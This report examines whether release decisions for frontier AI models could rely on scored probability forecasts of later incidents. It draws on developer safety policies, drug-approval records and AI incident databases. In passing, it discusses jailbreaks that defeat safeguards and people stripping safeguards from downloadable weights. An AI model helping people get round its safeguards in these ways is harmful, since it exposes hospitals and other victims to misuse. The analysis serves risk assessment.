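# Forecasting incidents after release as an input to AI model release decisions

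## How is the decision to release an AI model made, and what would a forecast add?

After training an AI model, a developer has to decide whether people outside the company may use it, in what form, and with what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that make harmful use harder, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Forecasting incidents after release means estimating, before that decision, how likely particular harms are once people have the model, and then checking the estimate against what happens. AI developers mostly have not worked with explicit probabilities, which weather services and insurers have used for decades. They test a model, describe its risks largely in words, and publish the results at release in a document called a system card, which also covers the model's safeguards.

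In this report, an incident is an event that implicates an AI system in actual harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. A hazard is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. For example, it is a hazard when a hobbyist posts a prompt that gets a chatbot to write working ransomware, and an incident when a gang then uses that ransomware to lock up a hospital's records. Many hazards never lead to incidents, so a forecast of one is a poor substitute for a forecast of the other.

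### Forms of release

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they differ most in how much the developer can take back.

| Form of release | Who can use the model, and how | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | A chosen group, such as trusted testers, under agreed terms | Nearly all future use; the developer knows who had access |
| Chat product | Anyone with an account, through the developer's own app or website | Future use, but not answers that users have already saved |
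| Programming interface (API) | Other companies' software, which sends requests to the developer's computers | Future use, at the price of breaking products that customers have built |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who copies the numerical parameters that make up the model | Almost nothing, since copies stay in circulation |

Incidents are harder to forecast when a model's weights can be downloaded. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard trained into the model or deployed with it. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the developer's filters will hold, or that the developer will be able to switch the model off when something goes wrong. They have to account for whatever people do with the copies for as long as the copies are useful.

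Limited access is often the first step of a staged release, in which a developer starts with a small group of users and widens access as evidence comes in. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google took this step on 30 September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time, withholding it from the general public over safety concerns. The first stage is useful to forecasters because it produces data about real use while the developer can still stop the wider release.

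### Release gates at the end of 2026

A release gate is a point at which a developer may release a model only if stated conditions are met. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies that set such conditions. The policies share a basic design in which the developer names a capability that would be dangerous if misused, tests whether the model has it, and requires stronger safeguards if it does.

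OpenAI decides whether to release a model under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one rated "Critical" could open new ones. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, a standard OpenAI highlighted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

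In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed there. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards but did not bar release, and OpenAI dated the model's system card two days after the announcement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but Astra's rating was still based on the existing version.

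Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of the Google framework, from April 2026. It defines "critical capability levels" for misuse of a model (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation) and for automated AI research. A lower tier of "tracked" levels covers harm that would be significant but not severe. When a model reaches a misuse level, staff build safeguards, attack them in tests, and write an assessment of the risk that remains. For a critical level they add a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides. Google lists what the assessment may weigh:

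- how well the safeguards work, and how likely someone is to get round them;
- how widely the company will deploy the model;
- what other public models can already do, and how well protected they are;
- how often related events have happened before, and how bad they were.

These are the parts of a forecast. Google's standard for release is also close to a forecast, because Google will release a model when it judges that "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the deployment has fallen to an acceptable level. But Google does not define "acceptable" numerically or require staff to put a number on the likelihood.

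Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed gate. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful may set the pace. The policy's thresholds cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI (systems that pursue ends their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly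 more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports. Each report must assess the remaining risk from every threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. None of these requirements includes a probability of harm. However, the automated-research threshold does involve a forecast, because it can be met if Anthropic expects the pace of AI progress to double for reasons plausibly connected with automation,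 even if it hasn't doubled yet.

So the three companies' gates depend on judgements about likelihood, but none requires the likelihood to be stated as a number. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, which left "not much of a commitment" for outsiders to check. The same complaint applies, less strongly, to the other two companies.

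### What the law requires before release

European rules come closest to requiring a probability. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign the Code commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each of these risks, and to going ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They can express the estimate as a number or in words such as "unlikely".

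In May 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices line up with California law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It includes a formal step for accepting risk and sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, to summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk. The statute sets numerical thresholds for severity (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident), but for probability it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, follows a similar approach. Both laws also require developers to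 report certain incidents after they happen, but these reports don't replace an estimate made beforehand.

This gap would be unusual in other safety work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the international guide for safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. In the process the paper describes, analysts first work out consequences and likelihood, then compare the result with criteria fixed in advance. AI developers have put a lot of work into studying consequences and describing dangerous capabilities, but they usually express likelihood in words rather than numbers.

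An adjective such as "unlikely" rests on the same subjective analysis as a numerical forecast, but nobody can check it afterwards. Numbers do have a drawback. Google concedes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its own assessments will involve "some level of subjective analysis", so a figure of 3% could look more solid than it is. But adjectives also make an argument harder to assess. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list a central claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", supported by four claims, two with "unlikely" and two with "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four weaker claims justify the stronger one depends on how strong each is and how far they overlap, which is hard to argue about without numbers. Readers also interpret the words differently. On the scale that US intelligence analysts use, "unlikely"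 means 20 to 45%, while the UN's climate panel uses it for anything from 0 to 33%.

### Four things a forecast can be about

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its new model to attack a hospital. At least four different predictions hide in that worry.

A developer can learn a good deal about a model's behaviour by testing it. For example, it can ask the model thousands of times, in a test environment, to write code that breaks into a hospital's network, and see whether the model does so. Developers already forecast behaviour in a limited way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic.

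One question to forecast is whether someone will find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The developer can hire testers to look for one, but they have only weeks. Outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is available, share what they find, and adapt to each fix. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) rightly treats robustness to jailbreaks separately from the model's dangerous capabilities, since a good result on one is little evidence about the other.

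Testing a model can't show whether someone will misuse it to attack a hospital, because that depends on who wants to attack hospitals this year, whether they prefer another developer's model or no model at all, and whether they fear getting caught.

**Harm in the world** from the attack also depends on whether the hospital has patched its software, has kept backups, and can divert ambulances. The developer doesn't control these things and usually has no information about them.

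Each prediction inherits the uncertainty of the one before and adds some of its own. For this particular route to harm, the probability is a product:

P(harm) = P(behaviour) × P(safeguard broken, given the behaviour) × P(misuse, given both) × P(harm, given all three)

In an invented example, the developer is fairly sure of the first term, at 0.85 to 0.95. It puts the second at 0.4 to 0.8, the third at 0.05 to 0.5 and the fourth at 0.02 to 0.3. Multiplying the low ends gives about 1 in 3,000, and multiplying the high ends gives about 1 in 9. Although the developer knows the model very well, its highest estimate is more than 300 times its lowest, and nearly all of that spread comes from the last two terms.

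A chatbot can cause harm without a jailbreak or a criminal, for example by giving a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. In such cases, a forecaster can estimate the harm directly from the model's behaviour. These accidents may be easier to forecast than attacks, at least where many people ask similar questions.

### From a vague worry to a question with an answer

A typical risk statement might read, "The model may give some help to criminals who carry out cyberattacks, but we consider serious harm unlikely." Nothing that happens after release could show this statement to be wrong. If criminals used the model in a cyberattack that shut down a hospital's computer systems, the developer could reply that the model helped only slightly, or that "unlikely" never meant "impossible".

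A version that someone could settle might read:

> If the developer opens the model to the public through its API by 1 March 2027, will a cyberattack within six months of release interrupt patient care at one or more hospitals for at least 24 hours, and will the developer, a court or a national cybersecurity agency publicly confirm within a further six months that the attackers used the model to write or run code for the intrusion?

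The event is a cyberattack on a hospital. The severity is 24 hours of interrupted care, the deadline is six months (with six more for investigators), and the condition is public release through the API by a given date. The model's causal role, which was the hardest part to choose, is that attackers used it to write or run code. A decision-maker would want to know whether the attack would have failed without the model, but nobody can observe that directly. An investigator can establish from logs that attackers used the model this way, but this criterion counts attacks that would have succeeded anyway and misses those in which no one discovers the model's part. The forecast therefore covers only confirmed involvement, and the probability of an attack that depended on the model could be higher or lower.

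For harms that happen often, forecasting how many times they will occur works better than forecasting whether they will occur at all. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) offer a template that asks how many harmful events occur per period among a given set of subjects exposed to a given risk. Their example takes conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts those per calendar year in which the AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They designed the template for monitoring harm that has already happened, but a developer could equally use it to forecast harm.

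### Making the forecast and scoring it

A forecaster would normally start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, such as per million conversations or per model released. Suppose twenty comparable models were released through an API and two of them had a confirmed hospital attack within six months. (These numbers are invented too.) The base rate is 10% per model. The exposure matters as much as the count because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how widely the systems are used, and how often a given amount of use causes harm.

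The forecaster then adjusts the figure up because the new model is better at finding security flaws, and down because the developer checks customers' identities. Say the forecaster settles on 20%. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds, which here is release through the API. A second conditional forecast, for limited access only, might be 5%. The developer needs the difference between the two to make a release decision, and that difference puts a number on what Google calls the "increase in likelihood of harm". If the developer opts for limited access, nobody can check the 20% forecast against what happened, because the API release it assumed did not take place.

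When a condition does come true, the forecast can get a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the 20% forecast:

No confirmed attack: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04  
Confirmed attack: (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a reckless forecaster can get lucky once. Over many forecasts, stated probabilities should match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of the events a forecaster puts at 20% should happen. This is called calibration. It isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives every model the base rate may be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in telling a dangerous release from a safe one.

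The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting their true beliefs. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is a penalty for misreporting that is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the risk was 20%, or anything else below 50%, would do best by reporting zero.

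Even the Brier score does little to discourage dishonest forecasts of very rare events. A developer who believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance but reports zero increases its expected penalty by only 0.0001. If the catastrophe happens, the dishonest report receives a penalty of 1 and the honest one 0.98. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so reporting zero for something that then occurs brings an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for the severe harms that the companies' gates target.

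## What can drug approval teach about forecasting harm before release?

Drug regulators have spent decades deciding what to release on incomplete evidence. Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trial results and judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Doctors then prescribe the drug to far more people than took it in the trials, and some harms are discovered only then. Records of approvals, warnings and withdrawals go back far enough to show how often this happens, and researchers have used them to study whether anyone could have predicted the harms.

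### Why trials miss harms

The FDA approved the antibiotic trovafloxacin in December 1997. None of the 7,000 patients in the drug's trials had suffered serious liver problems, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012). Within seven months, the agency had received more than 100 reports of liver toxicity, and some patients had needed transplants or died. The FDA then restricted the drug to inpatients with infections that threatened life or limb.

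Drug trials with 7,000 patients can miss a rare but serious harm. If a drug seriously harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that none of *n* trial patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so finding no cases in 7,000 people rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1 in 2,300. If a drug destroyed the liver of one patient in 5,000, there would be no cases in trials of this size about a quarter of the time. The drug would then injure about 200 of every million people who took it.

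Some harms are much rarer than that. Rotavirus vaccines slightly raise the risk of intussusception, in which one part of an infant's bowel slides into another. The Institute of Medicine puts the added risk at about one case per 51,000 to 68,000 vaccinated infants. A trial would have to vaccinate between 150,000 and 200,000 infants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case caused by the vaccine. A single case would prove little, because unvaccinated infants get the condition too.

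Trial patients also differ from the people who later take the drug. Companies often leave out patients who are sicker or who take other medicines. Some trials have a run-in period before assigning patients to groups, which can exclude people who tolerate the treatment badly. *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* (Daluwatte, Schotland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of carbamazepine. Doctors learned only decades after its approval that patients with a particular gene variant have a much higher risk of a severe skin reaction to it. Once a drug is on sale, doctors may also prescribe it for conditions that were not studied in the trials.

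Trials before approval can also be too short to reveal a harm. Canada approved a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin in 1992, and it stayed on the market for 21 years, longer than any such trial could have run, before concern about cancer ended its sale.

Drug trials predict the rare events that lead to withdrawals poorly, but they are a reasonable guide to a drug's ordinary effects. South Korea used to require companies to study new drugs again in routine practice, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* looked at 24 of these studies. Of the 22 that measured effectiveness, none found results significantly different from those of the earlier trials.

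### How often approved drugs turn out to be harmful

*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) tracked the 528 new active substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2%) had left the market, 19 strictly for safety reasons. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 1,271 days, or about three and a half years. Eleven of the 22 had never carried a serious safety warning.

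The withdrawal rate stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% for each five-year group of approvals over the two decades, which seems encouraging for anyone who wants to forecast from base rates. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 1999 had wanted to predict withdrawals among the next decade's approvals. Of the 295 substances approved in the 1990s, 12 eventually left the market. Applying that rate to the 233 approved in the 2000s gives nine or ten withdrawals, and there were ten.

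But the forecaster could not have known the rate. By the end of 1999, only four of those twelve drugs had been withdrawn, which would have implied about three withdrawals in the next decade. A base rate estimated from recent releases is too low whenever harm takes years to appear, and the same would be true of AI models.

Companies and regulators decide whether to withdraw a drug, so the withdrawal rate also partly measures their behavior. Reports of adverse reactions in Canada rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Lexchin suggests that if regulators got better at spotting problems but the withdrawal rate stayed flat, one explanation is that review before approval became less strict.

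Milder safety problems are far more common than withdrawals. Nicholas Downing and colleagues published the best-known American count in 2017. It found that about a third of the drugs the US approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a safety event, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026). Broader definitions give higher figures. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) counts every safety-related label change for 214 rare-disease drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that received early approval based on preliminary evidence.

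| Drugs | Outcome counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, approved 1990–2009 | Withdrawal | 4.2% | Lexchin |
| US, 1975–1999 | Withdrawal | 2.9% | Lexchin |
| EU, 1999–2009 | Withdrawal | 5.5% | Lexchin |
| US, 2001–2010 | Safety event after approval | About a third | Entwistle and colleagues |
| US rare-disease drugs, 1999–2018 | Any safety-related label change | 69.2% | Fan and colleagues |
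| Same drugs | Safety withdrawal | 0% | Fan and colleagues |
| US cancer drugs approved early, 2011–2020 | Any safety action | 69.2% | *Postmarket Safety Actions* |
| Same drugs | Safety withdrawal | 3.8% | *Postmarket Safety Actions* |

The chance that a new drug turns out to have a safety problem ranges from nearly zero to more than two in three, depending on what counts as a problem.

### Predicting the harms at approval

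Forecasters can't tell from base rates which drugs will fail, or how. Daluwatte and colleagues at the FDA built a classifier to predict 135 kinds of adverse event for individual drugs. They assumed that drugs which act in the same way on the same molecules in the body tend to have the same side effects.

The classifier compared each new drug with older drugs that acted in the same way on at least one of the same molecular targets. It used the older drugs' known side effects, taken from FDA labels and the scientific literature. It also used how similar the two drugs' chemical structures were, how much their targets overlapped, and how long the drugs had been on the market. It predicted an adverse event for the new drug if a large enough share of the older drugs were known to cause it.

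The researchers tested the classifier on 54 drugs that had been on sale for four to nine years, with 213 comparators, and repeated the evaluation on 10,000 random resamples of the data. Of the 135 adverse events, they couldn't model 26, which appeared on the label of at most one test drug. They rated 53 as well predicted, meaning that at least half of the classifier's positive predictions were correct in the median resample, and the other 56 as poorly predicted. The classifier did well on serotonin syndrome, a reaction with a well-understood mechanism, but badly on cardiac arrest, heart failure and sudden death. It did better on heart attacks, but this is still a serious weakness because heart and blood-vessel problems were the most common reason for drug withdrawals in Canada.

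A harder test was whether it could anticipate the safety changes that the FDA made to labels after approval. The answer depended on how many comparators had to agree:

| Share of comparators required | FDA's later changes that the classifier predicted | Predicted changes that the FDA made |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% | 28% |
| 70% | 13% | 32% |
| 90% | 11% | 34% |

Daluwatte and colleagues chose a setting of 70% because they cared more about avoiding false alarms than catching every problem. At that setting, the classifier missed 87% of the changes the FDA later made, and about two-thirds of its predictions had not come true. Some may still come true, since the change for calcitonin took 21 years. The researchers call the method preliminary and suggest using it to list side effects to watch for. That seems sensible, but the method would be a weak basis for refusing a drug.

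Other researchers have studied which facts known at approval are associated with later safety problems. In a study of rare-disease drugs, Fan and colleagues found that drugs approved for long-term use had 2.76 times as many safety-related label changes in their first five years as other drugs. Drugs that already carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, had 1.95 times as many (uncertainty range 1.02 to 3.73). *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites research linking faster approval to more safety events afterwards.

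Drugs with a boxed warning had about eight times the risk of a severe event, but much of this association comes from how severe events were defined. Of the 31 drugs with a severe event, 23 had an existing boxed warning that the FDA strengthened, which can't happen to a drug without one. Only eight received a new boxed warning. Fan and colleagues also described past approvals without testing whether their model could predict outcomes for drugs it had not seen. Their multipliers could help a forecaster adjust a base rate up or down, but without such a test we don't know how accurate the resulting forecasts would be.

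### Proposals to use forecasts in drug approval

Few people have proposed making explicit forecasts an input to drug approval. The Institute of Medicine came closest in 2012, when the FDA asked it how to weigh different kinds of safety evidence. Its committee recommended that the FDA write a public document for each drug at approval, called the Benefit and Risk Assessment and Management Plan, and update it whenever the agency reconsidered the drug. Staff would define the public health question, assess the benefits and risks, and then make the decision. The committee defined risk assessment to include determining how likely the harms are, but it wanted officials to weigh the evidence case by case, without a formula. If the FDA put numerical estimates in such a document, outsiders could later compare them with what happened.

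*Sharing R&D Risk in Healthcare via FDA Hedges* (Jørring, Lo and colleagues, 2017) analyses tradable contracts tied to FDA approval. A drug company could buy one that paid a fixed sum if its treatment failed at a given stage (Brennan, *FDA Hedges*, 2017). The contract's price would reveal how probable traders thought that failure was. Economists proposed these contracts to make medical research cheaper to finance by spreading its risks among more investors, not to help the FDA decide which drugs to approve.

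*Summary and Takeaways* outlines a more ambitious idea from the economist Robin Hanson for government decisions in general. Traders would bet on some measure of welfare if officials adopt a policy, and separately on the same measure if they reject it. Officials would then compare the two prices. A drug regulator could in principle use such markets to estimate expected deaths with and without approval. However, the prices can mislead when traders think the decision itself will reveal hidden information, a problem Hanson discusses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

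Michael Fischer, who runs a trial-forecasting site called Endpoint Arena, wants markets to influence research at an earlier stage. In Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech*, Fischer suggested that patients already taking a drug might notice unexpected benefits and bet on them, which would point researchers towards smaller, better-targeted trials. The site used only play money at the time. No drug regulator appears ever to have approved or refused a drug based on a market price or a scored forecast of later harm.

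### Kalshi's contracts on trials and approvals

Traders began staking real money on FDA decisions in 2026. By May, Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events, had listed a few contracts on the timing of these decisions, but traders had staked less than $50,000 on all its biotech contracts combined. In mid-July it began a larger pilot with AppliedXL, a company that uses AI to analyse biomedical data. The pilot opened with 13 contracts, according to Benzinga's *Kalshi Will Let Traders Bet on FDA Drug Approvals* (2026). An approval contract pays $1 if the FDA approves the drug and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%.

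The rules are stricter than those for most Kalshi markets. *Prediction Markets Meet Pharma*, the law firm Steptoe's account of the launch, explains that each contract specifies in advance the public document that will settle it, such as an FDA approval letter. AppliedXL decides how to interpret the document before trading starts. Kalshi checks that traders don't work for the companies involved. The pilot covers only late-stage trials that have finished enrolling patients, but Kalshi plans to add early-stage trials and smaller companies later.

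Kalshi argues that banks and drug companies already estimate a drug's chances in private, and that a market makes an estimate public and keeps it up to date. Critics accept that markets can pool information but point out that many people with inside knowledge of a trial can also affect its result. David Tsai, who runs clinical trials and started a petition against the contracts, told PharmaVoice that a single trial can easily involve more than 100 people, including couriers and hospital staff. Many of them don't work for any of the companies Kalshi checks. In Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (2026), Tsai gave the example of a pharmacist who bets on a cancer drug and then changes the infusion rate.

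Insider trading on drug trials is an old problem. In 2014 a US court sentenced the fund manager Mathew Martoma to nine years in prison for trading shares on confidential results from an Alzheimer's trial. Prosecutors put the profits and avoided losses at about $275 million. A Kalshi spokesman pointed out that short sellers already make far more money from failed trials than anyone could on the exchange. Windisch's essay *Clinical Trial Prediction Markets*, written before the July launch, gives the fair answer that a large company's share price depends on many things besides one trial, whereas a contract on that trial pays out on the trial alone.

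Windisch worries most that a market could change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the first five patients at one hospital happen to do badly, and someone on the staff bets against the drug. The odds fall, patients who look up the trial decide not to join, and the trial struggles to recruit. Fischer, by contrast, thinks patients should see the odds before they enrol. Kalshi's rule against listing trials that are still recruiting prevents most of the recruitment problem, and Windisch would allow markets after recruitment closes if operators also verified who was trading. Tampering by insiders would still be possible then.

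All of this concerns whether a drug will be approved, whereas a safety forecaster cares about whether it will cause harm afterward. If Kalshi had existed in 1997, a contract on trovafloxacin's approval would have paid out on the day the drug was approved, months before the reports of liver failure. Its price would have reflected what traders expected the FDA to do. A useful contract would have been on whether the FDA would restrict or withdraw the drug for safety reasons within, say, five years of approving it. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to treat a market on whether a company will release its next model by March as evidence that the release is safe.

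A market on harm from AI might also run into legal trouble. In November 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to ban contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individuals' deaths (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). On 4 December the federal regulator approved a rule that lets it review and block contracts involving several kinds of activity, including anything illegal under federal or state law (EconoTimes, 2026, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*). Unlike drug approval, a criminal cyberattack on a hospital is illegal, so the regulator could block a contract on it.

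### How far the comparison with AI goes

A randomised trial gives some patients the new drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. AI developers mostly test the model rather than its effect on people. This allows much larger samples, because a developer can run a model a million times while a drug company has to recruit every patient. If none of those million runs fails, the 3/*n* rule excludes failure rates above about 1 in 330,000, but only for the kinds of input the developer tried. Trial patients have the disease and take the drug, whereas test prompts may look little like what users will type. A developer could randomise access among volunteers to measure everyday harms such as bad medical advice, but could not run such a trial on people who attack hospitals.

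Exposure may be easier to measure for AI than for drugs. Canada's count of prescriptions is public, but Lexchin could find no public data on how many people had taken each withdrawn drug. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can count every conversation, though it can't track use by people who download the weights and run the model themselves.

Drugs are more stable than AI models. A molecule approved in 1990 is the same molecule in 2010, so twenty years of reports all concern one product. AI developers change models and safeguards after release and replace models quickly, and customers connect models to new tools. If a slow-acting harm took three and a half years to come to light, the median delay for drugs in Canada, the model that caused it would often have been retired already. Forecasters might instead reason from similar earlier models to the new one, as the FDA classifier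 did with drugs. But the classifier used laboratory measurements of similarity and still missed most later warnings, and AI forecasters have no equally settled way to measure how similar two models are.

The comparison with drug approval is weakest for deliberate misuse, because attackers adapt to each new safeguard, while a drug's toxicity doesn't change when the FDA issues a warning. Misuse also violates the assumptions of the 3/*n* rule, which are that each patient's risk is independent of the others' and stays the same after approval. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, the risk rises for every conversation at once. The steady 4% of drugs withdrawn in Canada is therefore a poor reason to expect a steady rate of AI misuse. It's a better precedent for accidents, where users aren't trying to get around safeguards.

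Regulators can act on a drug in stages. They can add a warning, as the FDA often does, or restrict the drug to hospitals. Sales of the cancer drug ponatinib stopped in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots, then resumed two months later for a narrower group of patients. An AI developer can do much the same with a model on its own servers, and faster, because it doesn't have to contact pharmacies. But withdrawal helps only after someone notices the harm. The painkiller rofecoxib was the tenth most prescribed medicine in Canada the year before it was withdrawn over heart risks. Nobody can recall downloadable weights, so the decision to release them has to rely much more on a forecast.

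The last difference is that the FDA, though it relies on data from manufacturers, can refuse approval, while AI companies largely make the release decision themselves. Even a regulator may not be fully independent. Critics told Canada's regulator that fees from drug companies had shifted its attention from safety towards speed. For forecasters, the FDA's most useful power may be requiring studies and reports after approval. It required at least one follow-up study for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Manufacturers must also report serious and unexpected reactions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* explains, and doctors and patients may report them too. The FDA received more than 1.8 million reports of adverse events in 2017 alone. Those reports are far from a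 complete or unbiased count of harm, but nobody could have scored the classifier's predictions without something like them.

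## Can records of past AI incidents supply base rates?

The closest AI equivalents to the FDA's side-effect reports are public databases that collect harms mostly from the news. Two of the main ones have very different totals. By the end of July 2026, the AI Incident Database had numbered its entries up to 1618. In early December, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, listed about 19,565, twelve times as many. Much of the gap comes from how the two projects work, so a base rate taken from either would partly reflect that project's methods.

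### Two ways of counting

Members of the public and specialists submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The editors accept alleged harm and near harm (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*), so an entry doesn't establish that an AI system caused harm. For example, the database has an entry for self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights without hitting anyone. It lists dangers that have not yet produced an event separately as "issues", which are close to what this report calls hazards.

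The database groups reports of the same incident into one entry, and in 2024 it held about 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. Outside researchers label the incidents by type of harm or cause, but the work is slow. By 2024 the two main labelling schemes each covered about a quarter of the incidents (214 and 188). MIT researchers have since used a language model to do the labelling, and it agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, according to MIT's *Incident timeline*.

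The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's automated process as of 2025. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. Language models use summaries to sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and the monitor uses the most common label. Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether to merge them. The OECD doesn't verify the news stories themselves.

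Hazards account for a good part of the larger total. Of 17 recent entries in early December 2026, the monitor had labelled nine as hazards. Some were only warnings, such as Elon Musk saying in interviews that AI might wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister telling students to watch out for deepfakes. The AI Incident Database would not give either of these an incident number.

The OECD and the AI Incident Database differ even more in how fast they add entries than in their totals. The OECD's count rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,660 by 5 December, or about 33 new entries a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 in May, June and July 2026, fewer than the OECD's software adds in five days.

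### From a count to a rate

The three factors behind a raw count multiply together:

recorded incidents = share of harms recorded × amount of use × harm per unit of use

A forecaster wants the last term and has to know the first two to find it.

The share of incidents recorded depends on what journalists cover and what editors look for. Both databases favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that they miss slow and diffuse harm. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton, an editor of one of the databases, describes noticing reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and then searching back through the local press. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new entries came from Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

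That makes even the database's recent growth hard to interpret. It added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (1153 to 1253 in Atherton's roundup for that quarter), then 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and then 148. The Kosovo entries alone could explain more than a third of the last jump, which otherwise looks like an acceleration.

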